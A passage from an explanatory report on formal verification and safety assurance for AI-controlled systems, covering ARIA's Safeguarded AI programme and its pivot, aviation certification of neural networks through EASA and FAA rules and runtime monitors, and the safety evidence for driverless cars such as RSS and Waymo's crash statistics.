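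The original ARIA thesis also addressed competition between countries. Using a simplified game theory model, Dalrymple argued that rivals could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The path would have to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way, though these figures depend on the assumptions of the game theory model. The agreement would also have to stop people from using the strongest AI models directly, and anyone who has such a model can easily write a loop like the one Hatfield-Dodds describes.

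### What attackers did to verified software

The best evidence for the approach comes from software. In the 2010s, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, in which engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles around verified components such as the seL4 kernel. One was a Boeing helicopter that could fly itself with a safety pilot on board. In the trials, attackers were given control of a less critical part of the helicopter's mission computer. They could disrupt that part but could not get from there to the software that flew the aircraft. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 version of the guaranteed-safety programme's thesis, describes the verified components as having held up under sustained attack.

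This was a hard test, since most attackers have to break in first. It also matched what the engineers had proved, because one of seL4's main functions is to isolate programs from each other. The helicopter could still have crashed because of a faulty engine or false navigation signals, which proofs about a kernel don't cover.

In her reply to the critics, Ammann goes further, writing that HACMS showed the feasibility of eliminating "all exploitable bugs" and that verified software might let defenders leave the contest with hackers altogether. Other evidence doesn't support that. In the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, most of the bugs were in the code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. For the car chargers, that layer would include the electricity meters, the radio links and the code that turns a plan into commands. Proofs remove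 many of the easier routes of attack, but attackers then look for others. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, a program can read one row so often that bits in the next row flip.

Such software is rare because it takes so much labour. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Dickson accepts that AI can help with proofs, but he expects modelling and specification to remain harder, and he doubts that AI will help much with either before it is dangerous. Ammann expected AI assistants to help with modelling, specification and proofs. She cited the rise in success rates on a standard set of mathematical problems, from 26% to 63% in a year.

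She was right about proofs. By 2026 AI agents had written and verified the Lean compression program, and Claude models had written PocketFlow's proofs. The flaws were in the compression program's unverified code and in specifications, including PocketFlow's rule about an empty list and those of many programs in VerusEval. Dickson had expected the problem of faulty specifications to remain.

This problem would especially affect one application in the 2024 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to replace old, insecure software with verified versions, and to infer from the old code what the software is meant to do. If the old program lets anyone log in with an empty password, the AI may take this for a feature and prove that the new program does the same. People who know what the software is for have to catch such mistakes, and they may never have written their intentions down. Ammann's thesis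 lists a 2026 paper by Shuvendu Lahiri whose title calls "intent formalization" a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents.

Ammann herself now makes a similar point, writing that people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. ARIA is funding tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions and show them to a human reviewer. For the car chargers, such a tool might show the reviewer that the specification allows a plan under which no car ever charges.

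### ARIA changes course

The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple planned it as an answer to three claims that sceptics make:

- Nobody can write a formal definition of safety for a system that acts on the real world.
- Even if they could, training an AI that provably meets the specification would not be competitive.
- Even if it were, nobody would use such an AI.

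He gave each claim its own track. The first would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second would train a controller that has proven safety limits and outperforms existing controllers, at least in simulation. The third would deploy such a system in a real organisation.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the second track just before applications for its main funding closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he thought he would probably select none of the teams. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. The £18 million set aside for the track went to the tools.

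ARIA then cancelled the next round of the third track, which was meant for physical systems such as grids and supply chains. Projects already under way continued. The plan had been to show a way of deploying AI that would be much safer than giving people a general-purpose chatbot. It relied on the possibility that developers would not release AI powerful enough to be dangerous, which ARIA says events have proved wrong.

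Ammann took over as director, and in her thesis of May 2026 she turned the programme's applications towards cybersecurity. She writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. Dalrymple has suggested a verified firewall for power stations, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

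The first decision was mainly about timing, since a public agency has little reason to spend £18 million on training specialised models if general-purpose ones can already write proofs. This progress makes finding proofs look easier than it did in 2024, but it also leaves less time to write good world models before companies put AI in charge of the systems being modelled.

The loss of hope for an agreement is a political matter. Even a gatekeeper that worked perfectly on a grid would not stop someone from downloading a powerful model and running it without one. This is a serious problem for the original plan, which relied on many countries and companies making the same choice, but it doesn't affect whether the operator of a single grid should use a gatekeeper.

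The critics could see ARIA's move to software as a concession, because software is where the gap between a model and the system it describes is smallest. ARIA gives other reasons: AI has made cyberattacks a more urgent problem, and researchers get results faster in software than in physical systems. Both reasons are plausible, and neither shows that a verified controller for a power grid would have failed.

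ARIA stopped most of the work that would have tested the second and third claims, so it has not refuted them. Ammann still names grids, transport and medical devices as later goals, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. The call that closed in July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them.

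## How aviation regulators use partial proofs

ARIA's programme set out to prove AI systems safe before they control anything dangerous, whereas aviation regulators have approved safety-critical software for decades without a proof of the whole system. The regulators require more evidence when a failure could do more harm, and a proof can supply part of that evidence.

### How ordinary aircraft software gets approved

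Most software on airliners follows a standard called DO-178C. Engineers work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. This sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how much of the code the tests must exercise.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
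| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The developer writes the tests from the requirements, not from the code. If the tests never run some line of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may do something nobody asked for. Measuring coverage can therefore reveal unintended behaviour.

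A supplement, DO-333, allows developers to replace some tests and reviews with formal proofs if they can justify that the method is sound. They still have to test on the real hardware, because a proof about source code can't rule out a faulty processor. *Case Introduction* (2019), a presentation by the large avionics maker Collins Aerospace, says that formal methods eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

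### Why learned behaviour doesn't fit

These methods assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that this assumption fails for neural networks because much of what the network should do is implicit in its training data, and nobody can point to the weights that implement a particular requirement.

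Test coverage also fails for neural networks, because every input exercises all the units to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100%. The same few loops of code run both a well-trained network and one with random weights, so a test covers both equally well. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) concludes that coverage can't detect unintended behaviour in a network, or gaps in its requirements and data.

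### EASA's approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority the machine has. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to any decision
- **Level 1:** it helps a person to understand a situation or make a decision
- **Level 2:** it makes decisions or acts, and a person oversees it
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention.

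A system with little authority can still be dangerous. A program that suggests a more economical altitude and one that tells the pilot whether the runway is clear could both be Level 1. EASA therefore wants the evidence to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the output. A pilot with two seconds to spot bad advice may well miss it, and EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

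EASA says a tool may not need approval if people fully and independently verify its output. Dalrymple's gatekeeper relies on the same reasoning.

The developer also declares an operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system may work. For a camera that helps with landing, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and a list of runways. A narrow domain reduces the evidence required, but a person or a monitoring system must detect when the aircraft leaves it. It is easy to detect when the aircraft exceeds a speed limit, but much harder to detect when glare exceeds its limit.

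Within the domain, EASA requires "learning assurance". Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. They check that the data are complete and correctly labelled, test the network on separate data and record how they produced each version. To address the implementation gap, they also have to show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer doesn't make it worse, and work out which checks to repeat if they later change that computer.

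One objective calls for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs. Such limits are usually statistical, but Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method that gives a mathematical guarantee. Cofer's list of tools includes one ingredient for such a guarantee, a bound on how fast the network's output can change between data points.

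Suppose a network estimates the fuel in a tank from sensor readings, and its developers have tested it at every whole degree of the aircraft's tilt and found errors of at most 5 kg. Verification shows that the estimate changes by at most 10 kg per degree, and physics limits the correct answer to the same rate of change. Every tilt in the tested range is within half a degree of a test point, and over that distance the estimate and the correct answer can each change by at most 5 kg. The error is therefore at most 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 kg.

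Like Bak and Tran's grid of aircraft encounters, this works only when there are few inputs. Ten inputs with 20 test values each would need about 10 trillion tests. The method also requires a limit on how fast the right answer can change, and nobody has one for questions like whether an image shows a runway.

Where nobody can fully explain how the network reaches its answers, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and at other levels it will accept only networks that were trained on labelled examples and finished training before going into use. Developers can't get a lower level just by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system.

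### Proofs about the life of a bearing

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an industrial neural network in a joint project called ForMuLA. The network, described in EASA's 2023 report *IPC Project ForMuLA*, estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground.

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the network as a test problem for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property for the network. Suppose the network reads a series of vibration measurements and estimates that a bearing has 200 hours left.

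- **Robustness:** if the measurements change slightly, the estimate must stay close to 200 hours.
- **Monotonicity:** if the bearing's condition gets worse, the estimate must not go up.
- **If-then:** if the measurements are all in a stated range, the estimate must be in a stated range too.

Monotonicity should hold for every possible series of measurements, which is a very large set to verify. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) instead checked properties around each record in their test data, which is much easier. For the bearing above, 200 is then a fixed number, and the verifier could check that the estimate stays at or below 200 for every increase in vibration of up to 10%.

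That is weaker than the original requirement. A network that estimates 150 hours when vibration is 4% higher and 190 hours when it is 8% higher would pass, even though its estimate goes up as the bearing gets worse. The proofs also don't cover bearings unlike any in the test data. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how much the local checks could miss.

They combined abstract interpretation with simulation. Abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes the interval arithmetic described at the start, can prove a property but may return "unknown". Simulation then searches for a counterexample, which would show that the property is false. If it finds none, the property is still neither proved nor disproved.

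EASA says the project addressed its objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. The robustness proofs are evidence that the trained model is stable, and the monotonicity and if-then properties help show that the network behaves as intended. The team checked data quality with statistical methods.

None of these proofs shows that the estimates are accurate. A network that output "200 hours" for every bearing would be robust and would never raise its estimate for a bearing in worse condition. Checking an if-then property could reveal this flaw, but only data from real bearings can show whether 200 hours is right for a particular bearing. EASA also concluded that "Scalability and applicability of formal methods (FM) tools need further development".

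Such partial evidence can be enough because a bad estimate from the network should cost the airline money but not endanger the aircraft. Airlines can get "maintenance credit" for health monitoring, which lets them use its results in place of some scheduled maintenance. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) notes that this credit is limited to tasks that don't affect safety.

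### A simple backup that takes over

If a network has to do more than advise a mechanic and engineers can't prove it safe, they can surround it with simpler software that they can verify. This approach is called runtime assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes monitors that check for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the rest of the system should keep that from affecting safety. The standard ASTM F3269-17 describes this practice for unmanned aircraft.

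Cofer describes a demonstration with two test aircraft, one acting as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around the intruder. Other software predicted where each route would lead, checked whether the aircraft would stay far enough apart, and chose which route to fly. The scenarios included moving bad weather and a network the team had deliberately made defective.

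As with the backup for the car chargers, the monitor has to switch to the backup early enough. If two aircraft are approaching each other at 250 metres per second and the backup needs 20 seconds to get clear, it must take over before they are 5 km apart. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to switch at a distance of at least 5.25 km, because the aircraft could otherwise pass the 5 km mark between checks. Engineers can prove that the switch happens in time without analysing the network.

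But the proof depends on what the monitor can detect. In Cofer's demonstration, the intruder's position came from ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their own positions. A monitor that relied on ADS-B alone would miss an aircraft that wasn't broadcasting. The prediction could also be wrong if the intruder turned. If a network finds the runway in camera images, the monitor needs another way to locate it, such as satellite navigation. Sometimes there is also no safe alternative to switch to, particularly in the last moments of a landing.

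Verifying the network is still useful because it can show where the backup will have to take over. Collins engineers used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### The FAA and the cruise-level network

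The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with individual products and plans to write general standards later. When a product doesn't fit the existing rules, the FAA and the company agree on what evidence will be acceptable and record the agreement in an "issue paper". The first approvals will be for networks that don't change after deployment.

Collins used this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that takes much more computation. The software is at level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational domain, an account of the training and data, and test results. The FAA approved the issue paper, which applies to several FAA equipment standards.

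This is the clearest case so far of a regulator accepting evidence for a learned function, but the agreement covers only how to show compliance and does not permit anyone to install a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues list no formal proof among the evidence. They expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals of AI applications by the end of 2025, but EASA's account of its work in September 2026 mentions none.

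The FAA is also concerned that a standard now in preparation puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and not enough on the network they deploy. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Robustness proofs fit this approach well because they establish a limit on a particular network's sensitivity, whereas careful training only makes low sensitivity more likely.

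For harder cases, the FAA and NASA are considering a more general form of safety argument. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, try it on a hypothetical level A network that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. The developer has to argue for three properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements describe what people need.
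- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does is harmless.

A formal proof mainly helps with correctness. Intent concerns the specification gap, and innocuity covers the unintended behaviour that tests of a network can easily miss. The FAA published the study, but it is not FAA policy.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA's specific rules for AI are still proposals. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a set of general specifications written in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.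 EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licences to drones.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards these domain-specific requirements. EASA's list of recent publications that month included the first proposal but not the second.

EASA's technical guidance is further along. In June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and AI based on explicit rules. The consultation closed on 12 August. In the meantime, EASA handles applications through special conditions based on the concept papers.

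Formal methods are one option under this guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal analysis of neural networks, runtime monitors and automatic generation of test data "are being explored as acceptable means of compliance". A developer can offer a proof as evidence for a particular objective, but EASA also considers tests and statistical arguments.

The standard known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States is meant to give the FAA and its European counterpart a common method. Its drafters scheduled the first edition for mid-2026. They limited it to levels C and D because they could not agree on guidance for A and B. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 talk at the DATE conference, predicts that formal methods will "play a large role" in meeting the new objectives.

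### Matching authority to evidence

The rule is to give a system only as much authority as the evidence supports, and only in the conditions the evidence covers. Errors are tolerable in the bearing network because it affects only maintenance that isn't critical to safety, and in the altitude network because a pilot decides whether to follow it. Developers who want either network to do more need better evidence first.

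Cofer suggests two places to start. The first is level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, so a developer could test the network much like any other software. The second is a simple network with a few numerical inputs, each within a known range. Cofer thinks such a network could qualify even for level A if the developer uses proofs, ordinary mathematics or very dense testing to show that it has no unintended behaviour. Large networks that interpret images could not yet meet that standard.

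Regulators have not accepted the second idea for levels A and B, and they have good reason to be cautious. The ACAS Xu networks steered aircraft into near-collisions in simulation, even though each network has only five numerical inputs.

The rule also depends on people judging the effects of a failure correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software as less than catastrophic. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was ordinary software that met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes.

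The main complaint about this approach is that it is slow. Assured Autonomy, a research project involving Collins and Stanford University, warns that barriers to certification "will delay or prevent the deployment of crucial safety functions". Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, want networks that spot obstacles and find casualties in poor conditions. They fear that having to satisfy two regulators separately will make such products too expensive. Delay can also lead to deaths. Paul and colleagues give the example of Helios Airways Flight 522, whose pilots became incapacitated in 2005. An aircraft that could land itself might have saved the people on board.

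EASA holds that "Introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations". Aviation's safety record gives some support to that position. According to Arnold Barnett of MIT, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and pilot training also contributed, so we can't tell from the record how much the software rules achieved. The record also doesn't count the people whom a delayed safety function would have saved.

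The safety record is a stronger argument for caution on airliners than on other aircraft. Airliners have so few fatal accidents that a new function can prevent only a few deaths, while a fault in it could cause hundreds. The balance may differ for a rescue helicopter flying in fog near power lines, where the existing risk is much higher. The FAA's roadmap allows for such differences and suggests gaining early experience with AI on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

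## Driverless cars put on the road without a full proof

Delay can lead to far more deaths on the road than in the air. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers in several American cities in cars with no human driver. Nobody has proved these cars safe, and no American regulator demanded a proof. But researchers have proved some things about how a car should keep its distance from others.

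### A formula for the following distance

The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed while working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Don't run into the car ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
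- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they imagine the worst case. The car ahead brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up until it reacts, then brakes gently. The distance that just avoids a collision is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, and ρ the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The car ahead brakes by at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

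Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

1. During the response, the car behind covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 124.0 m to stop.
3. The car ahead covers 56.3 m before it stops.
4. The safe distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m.

If the car behind can brake at only 3 m/s², the distance rises to about 125 m. A car that kept the 83 m gap with those weaker brakes could hit the stopped car at about 16 m/s (35 mph).

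The proof that a car obeying the rule never hits the one ahead works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe-distance formula leaves just enough room for this, so the episode ends without a crash, and the same argument covers the next episode. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest.

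*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check the rule for cars in the same lane, and translated the proved model into Python to compare it with simulated driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original paper did not put its rules into formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences.

### What the formula leaves open

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that the decisions of a car using RSS will never cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules. They don't promise that the car will never crash, because a car with others on all sides can't stop them from hitting it, and they note that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked.

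In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did nothing wrong under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but the crash still counts in statistics that ignore fault.

The guarantee depends on the values in the formula. If the car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly would remove that risk but increase the safe distance to 139 m. Even 83 m is more than the 60 m that a two-second gap gives at this speed, and other drivers may move into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the choice determines how cautiously the cars drive and how well traffic flows.

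The proof also assumes that the car knows where everything is, so a car that follows RSS perfectly can still hit a pedestrian it hasn't detected. To make sensing errors rare enough, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on separate systems that can each detect the same object. If two systems each fail in one hour out of 30,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could then check each system with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of billions. But heavy rain can impair cameras and laser sensors together, and then the failures aren't independent.

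### Why RAND arrived at 275 million miles

The alternative is to drive the cars and record what happens. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless car has the same rate, its chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than this, n must be large enough for Rⁿ to fall to 5%:

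n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles, assuming no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles of driving, which would take that fleet about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries would need only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, and called for rules that change as evidence comes in.

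Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will demand cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, and they say it would take 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car is that safe. With RAND's death rate and 95% confidence, it would take 275 billion. They also argue that any change to the planning software means driving the miles again, because one new line of code could introduce a new fault. They don't think simulation solves this, because a simulator that accurately predicts one version's crashes may not model how people react to an odd manoeuvre by the next version.

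Discarding a car's driving record after every update is too strict, since a small change is unlikely to make a car dangerous after 100 million safe miles. But nobody has a reliable formula for how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Better than average or nearly perfect

If test driving can't establish in advance how safe driverless cars are, regulators have to choose how much safety to require before release. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars to be sold when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, the early policy saved more lives in most of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term.

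| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Most of the benefit in the early scenario depends on the assumption that the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. With 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles would save about 185 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save more than 26,000. Early release therefore helps mainly if it makes the cars improve or spread sooner. If developers could reach the 90% level by 2035 using simulation and supervised test cars, most of the benefit would come without releasing the 10% version first.

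The model can't show which of these is true, because users supply the rates of improvement and adoption and the model calculates the deaths that follow, as *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains. In the NBC News article *There May Be One Million Reasons Self-Driving Cars Make Sense*, Joyce Pressley, an injury researcher at Columbia University, said the projected savings looked too high, partly because it takes decades to replace the cars on the road. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

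The total number of lives saved also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 65 occupants and 25 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10%, but pedestrians, who never agreed to the trial, would be in more danger. A regulator could prevent this by requiring driverless cars to be safer for each group.

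Kalra herself warned that a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between the two policies. Two serious crashes have since tested that warning. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver wasn't watching the road, and Uber later sold its self-driving business. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service the following year. But Waymo kept expanding, so the damage to trust has so far been much narrower than Kalra feared.

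### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
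| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row means the driverless cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, so the cars don't seem to protect their passengers by putting these groups at greater risk. The smallest clear reduction in injury crashes was 48%, for those in which one vehicle hits another from behind. That is plausible, since a driverless car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

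The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not apply this correction to the figures for airbags and serious injuries.

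Other limits are harder to remove. The comparison leaves out freeways, the data include no appreciable snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The 82% therefore can't be assumed to hold on a rural road in winter. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks suitable mileage data for human drivers. It compares its well-maintained fleet with all cars on the road, including old ones, although an earlier insurance study of 25 million miles found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

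The record also provides little evidence about deaths. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of RAND's minimum. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, looked at about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results varied a lot by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco,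 and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures show injury crashes down by 90% in San Francisco and 84% in Austin. The two analyses probably count different kinds of crash, but differences this large are a reason to treat any single percentage with caution.

Waymo ran a small fleet of taxis and reached a safety level close to RAND's stricter thresholds, at least on the streets it uses, after driving less than 0.01% of the distance that Americans drive in a year. This matches neither of RAND's scenarios, and nobody sold driverless cars that were 10% safer in 2020. Waymo's record suggests developers can build a much safer car without first selling a slightly safer one to millions of people.

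Driving on public roads may still have made the cars safer. At 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag, or 0.48 per million miles. The current totals imply a rate of about 0.23 per million miles since then. Experience may not be the reason for the drop, because Waymo also expanded into new areas and changed its software during that time.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

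Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before release, through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The goal is "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo lists the hazards, sets criteria for accepting each new version, and tests the version against them. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving and how the company runs the service. Waymo then uses these crash statistics to check whether the process works, and doesn't claim that they show its cars are safe enough.

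A safety case can include proofs, for example of a following-distance rule, alongside simulations, track tests and road data. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what risk is unreasonable, and here it is the company that wants to release the car. Waymo also cites RAND's study as a reason not to wait for perfection.

The public figures can't easily replace this judgment for a new release, because they combine every version of the software. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. Over its first 5 million miles, the cars would have about 7 such crashes instead of 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

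### The school buses

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. American drivers generally have to wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. The district reported more cases after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

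The cars hit no children in these cases, so the cases don't appear in Waymo's injury statistics. A fleet could pass school buses illegally for months before it hit a child, and during that time its injury rate could stay far below that of human drivers. Crash rates are therefore a poor way to find a fault that is common in one rare situation and usually does no harm.

RSS would not necessarily have prevented it either. Its rule about limited visibility requires the car to take care in case the bus is hiding a child, but a car could satisfy that rule by creeping past slowly and still break the law. Engineers could add a rule to the specification that the car must not pass a school bus showing its stop sign. A verifier could then check whether the planning software always obeys that rule. This would catch a mistake in the car's decisions, but not a failure of its cameras to detect the sign.

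### What regulators require instead

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The standards don't test how a car drives itself. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) wrote that a driverless car could therefore be "completely compliant and still unsafe", for example if it drove straight into a wall.

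The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates driverless cars mainly after their release. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. States decide whether the cars may operate. California requires permits, which allowed it to stop Cruise. A state law that took effect there in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Congress has considered national legislation since 2017. A House bill introduced in early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require developers to prepare a safety case.

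This approach lets a good system onto the road quickly, and the crash reports made Waymo's comparison possible. It also leaves the public to find some of the faults, as the school-bus cases show.

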